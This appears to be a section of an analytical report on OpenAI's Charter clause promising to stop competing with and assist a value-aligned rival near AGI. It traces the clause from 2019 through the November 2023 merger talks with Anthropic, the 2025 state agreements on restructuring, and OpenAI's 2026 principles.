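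Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, pushed for what his notes call a "merge and assist" clause, according to Tech Brew. It was his main safety demand when Microsoft invested in the company in 2019. As the deal closed, he discovered that Microsoft could veto any such merger. If so, OpenAI could not fully keep its public promise without Microsoft's permission, though it could still have assisted a rival in other ways. Amodei later left to found Anthropic, which is now the rival most likely to benefit from the clause.

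OpenAI's leaders continued to cite the clause. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, lists it with the cap on investors' returns as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. When an open letter asked for a pause a few weeks later, OpenAI could have told the signatories that it already had a plan for the last stage of the race, though the plan applied only if another developer was ahead.

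### The merger talks of November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, and the remaining directors soon met with Anthropic to discuss a proposed merger. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had voted for the dismissal, confirmed the contact under oath in May 2026, according to the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. He was testifying in a lawsuit Musk filed in 2024. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk accused Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit's mission, while Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it.

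According to Sutskever, Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, joined a call with OpenAI's directors, and Anthropic was enthusiastic. Sutskever opposed the idea, and practical obstacles ended the talks. *Disappearing Emails*, a personal blog post about the trial by ppb1701, says the companies were within days of merging, which seems too strong for discussions that had barely begun.

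According to the same post, Helen Toner, another director, defended the merger by saying that destroying the company could be "consistent with the mission". Other accounts say she made the remark while arguing with executives who had warned that OpenAI would collapse if Altman didn't return. Either way, Toner was willing to put the mission ahead of the company's survival, and the assist clause is based on the same idea.

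That similarity is not evidence that the directors were applying the clause, whose conditions don't appear to have been met. GPT-4 was still ahead of its competitors in November 2023, and the immediate reason for the talks was a leadership crisis, not a rival being close to AGI.

The crisis does suggest that the promise would be hard to carry out. Hundreds of employees threatened to resign, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within days. A board that invoked the clause would have to persuade a similar group of employees and investors, who now have much more to lose, to help a competitor. Sutskever, who has since left OpenAI, testified that his stake in it was worth about $7 billion. If most of the staff went to a third company instead, their work would benefit that company rather than the one the board meant to help.

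### Was it ever legally binding?

The clause had its strongest legal basis after 2019, when OpenAI set up a commercial company under the nonprofit's control. Not For Private Gain (2025), a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, quotes that company's operating agreement, which put the company's duty to the mission and the Charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit. The attorneys general supervise charities, so they could enforce that duty through the nonprofit's board. Anthropic was not a party to the agreement and probably could not have sued for the promised help.

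In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have left the Charter's future uncertain. The commercial business would become a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose), and the nonprofit would no longer run it. Critics petitioned California to intervene. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI complained that the critics had misunderstood its "ongoing commitment to its founding principles".

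Both states required more definite commitments before they allowed a revised restructuring in October 2025. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the company's use of the Charter's principles among the commitments the department secured. A lawyer in that office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got", according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

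California's wording is less demanding. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company agrees to publish the Charter, which the memorandum describes as the principles the company will use to carry out the mission. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission or control, but this requirement doesn't cover changes to the Charter. The memorandum identifies the Charter by its address on OpenAI's website, so it's unclear whether OpenAI may rewrite the page. But neither side can end the agreement alone, and a court in San Francisco would settle disputes.

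Campaigners have described the result differently. The summary of an interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* says the promise is still binding. In a more cautious statement signed that same month, Whitmer and others wrote that OpenAI had recommitted itself to the promise, but that the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it isn't.

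If OpenAI renounced the Charter outright, the attorneys general could argue that it had broken its agreement with them. They would find it much harder to prove that OpenAI had wrongly refused to assist a particular rival, because they would have to show that the rival was value-aligned and ahead of OpenAI, and that the trigger for assistance, which the Charter describes only as "typical", applied.

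Another of the states' conditions, which may help them more, requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests, on safety and security issues. If assisting a rival counts as a safety issue, the directors can't refuse just because investors would lose money. They could still refuse on the grounds that humanity would be better off if OpenAI won. When the restructuring took effect, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, so neither board was likely to overrule the other.

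### Did the clause apply in 2026?

In March 2026 critics argued that OpenAI had reached the point at which its Charter required it to stop competing. They were right only if a particular rival was value-aligned, safety-conscious, ahead of OpenAI, and more likely than not to build AGI within two years.

AI executives' forecasts that AGI will be built soon give some support to the claim about timing, but they don't show how likely any one company is to build it. A rival's higher place in a ranking of public models is also weak evidence, since the order can change with the next release.

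OpenAI also did not accept that it was behind. In April it told investors that its early push for computing power gave it a key advantage over Anthropic, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) reported. OpenAI was trying to reassure investors shortly after Anthropic had announced a more powerful model, so this is not a neutral assessment, but it shows how OpenAI would have answered a request to apply the clause. Critics could reasonably ask OpenAI to explain itself, but they could not show that any particular rival had met the clause's conditions.

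The case was stronger by December, when Anthropic had the top-ranked public model and a better one it had not released. But its public lead over OpenAI was small, and nobody outside OpenAI knew how good OpenAI's unreleased models were. Pachocki's warning about the state of alignment at every lab also makes it harder for OpenAI to call any rival safe enough to assist.

### Whether the promise still stands

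On April 26, 2026, OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). Its new principles are democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability, and they do not include the assist clause. Desmarais (2026) concluded in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project.

A different clause about AGI, in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, seemed to disappear the next day. It had long provided that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison, 2026). Its apparent removal didn't change OpenAI's promise to assist a rival.

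There are good reasons to consider the assist clause obsolete. In a policy agenda published in June, OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by the five new principles. The clause suits a world with one leading project and one obvious runner-up. Defending its restructuring in May 2025, OpenAI said its old capped-profit structure no longer made sense in "a world of many great AGI companies", and the same reasoning could apply to a promise to merge with one of them. The new principles begin by opposing the concentration of power in a few hands, which a merger of leading laboratories would increase.

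The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) reports that Altman described to staff a possible future in which the main laboratories merge or pool their research in an international consortium. This resembles the assist clause, except that governments would be involved and no single laboratory would win. But Altman reportedly favoured international oversight instead, and told staff that OpenAI must not fall behind its competitors.

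On the other hand, the Charter is still on OpenAI's website with the clause intact, introduced in the present tense as the principles the company uses. Altman's new principles don't mention the clause. He promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change, so it would be strange for the company to have withdrawn such an unusual promise by leaving it out. He also foresees periods when OpenAI will need to work with "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, which is compatible with the older promise but requires much less of the company.

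The agreements with the two states are the best reason to think the clause still commits OpenAI. A company can't cancel an undertaking to an attorney general by publishing a new list of principles six months later. The promise therefore remains formally in place, but OpenAI has so much discretion over when it applies that Anthropic would be foolish to count on OpenAI's help.

In November 2025, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose any plans for carrying out the promise. OpenAI could answer by naming an outside judge and stating how much computing power it would give a qualifying rival. If it no longer intends to assist anyone, it could instead ask the attorneys general to release it from the clause and publicly explain why.
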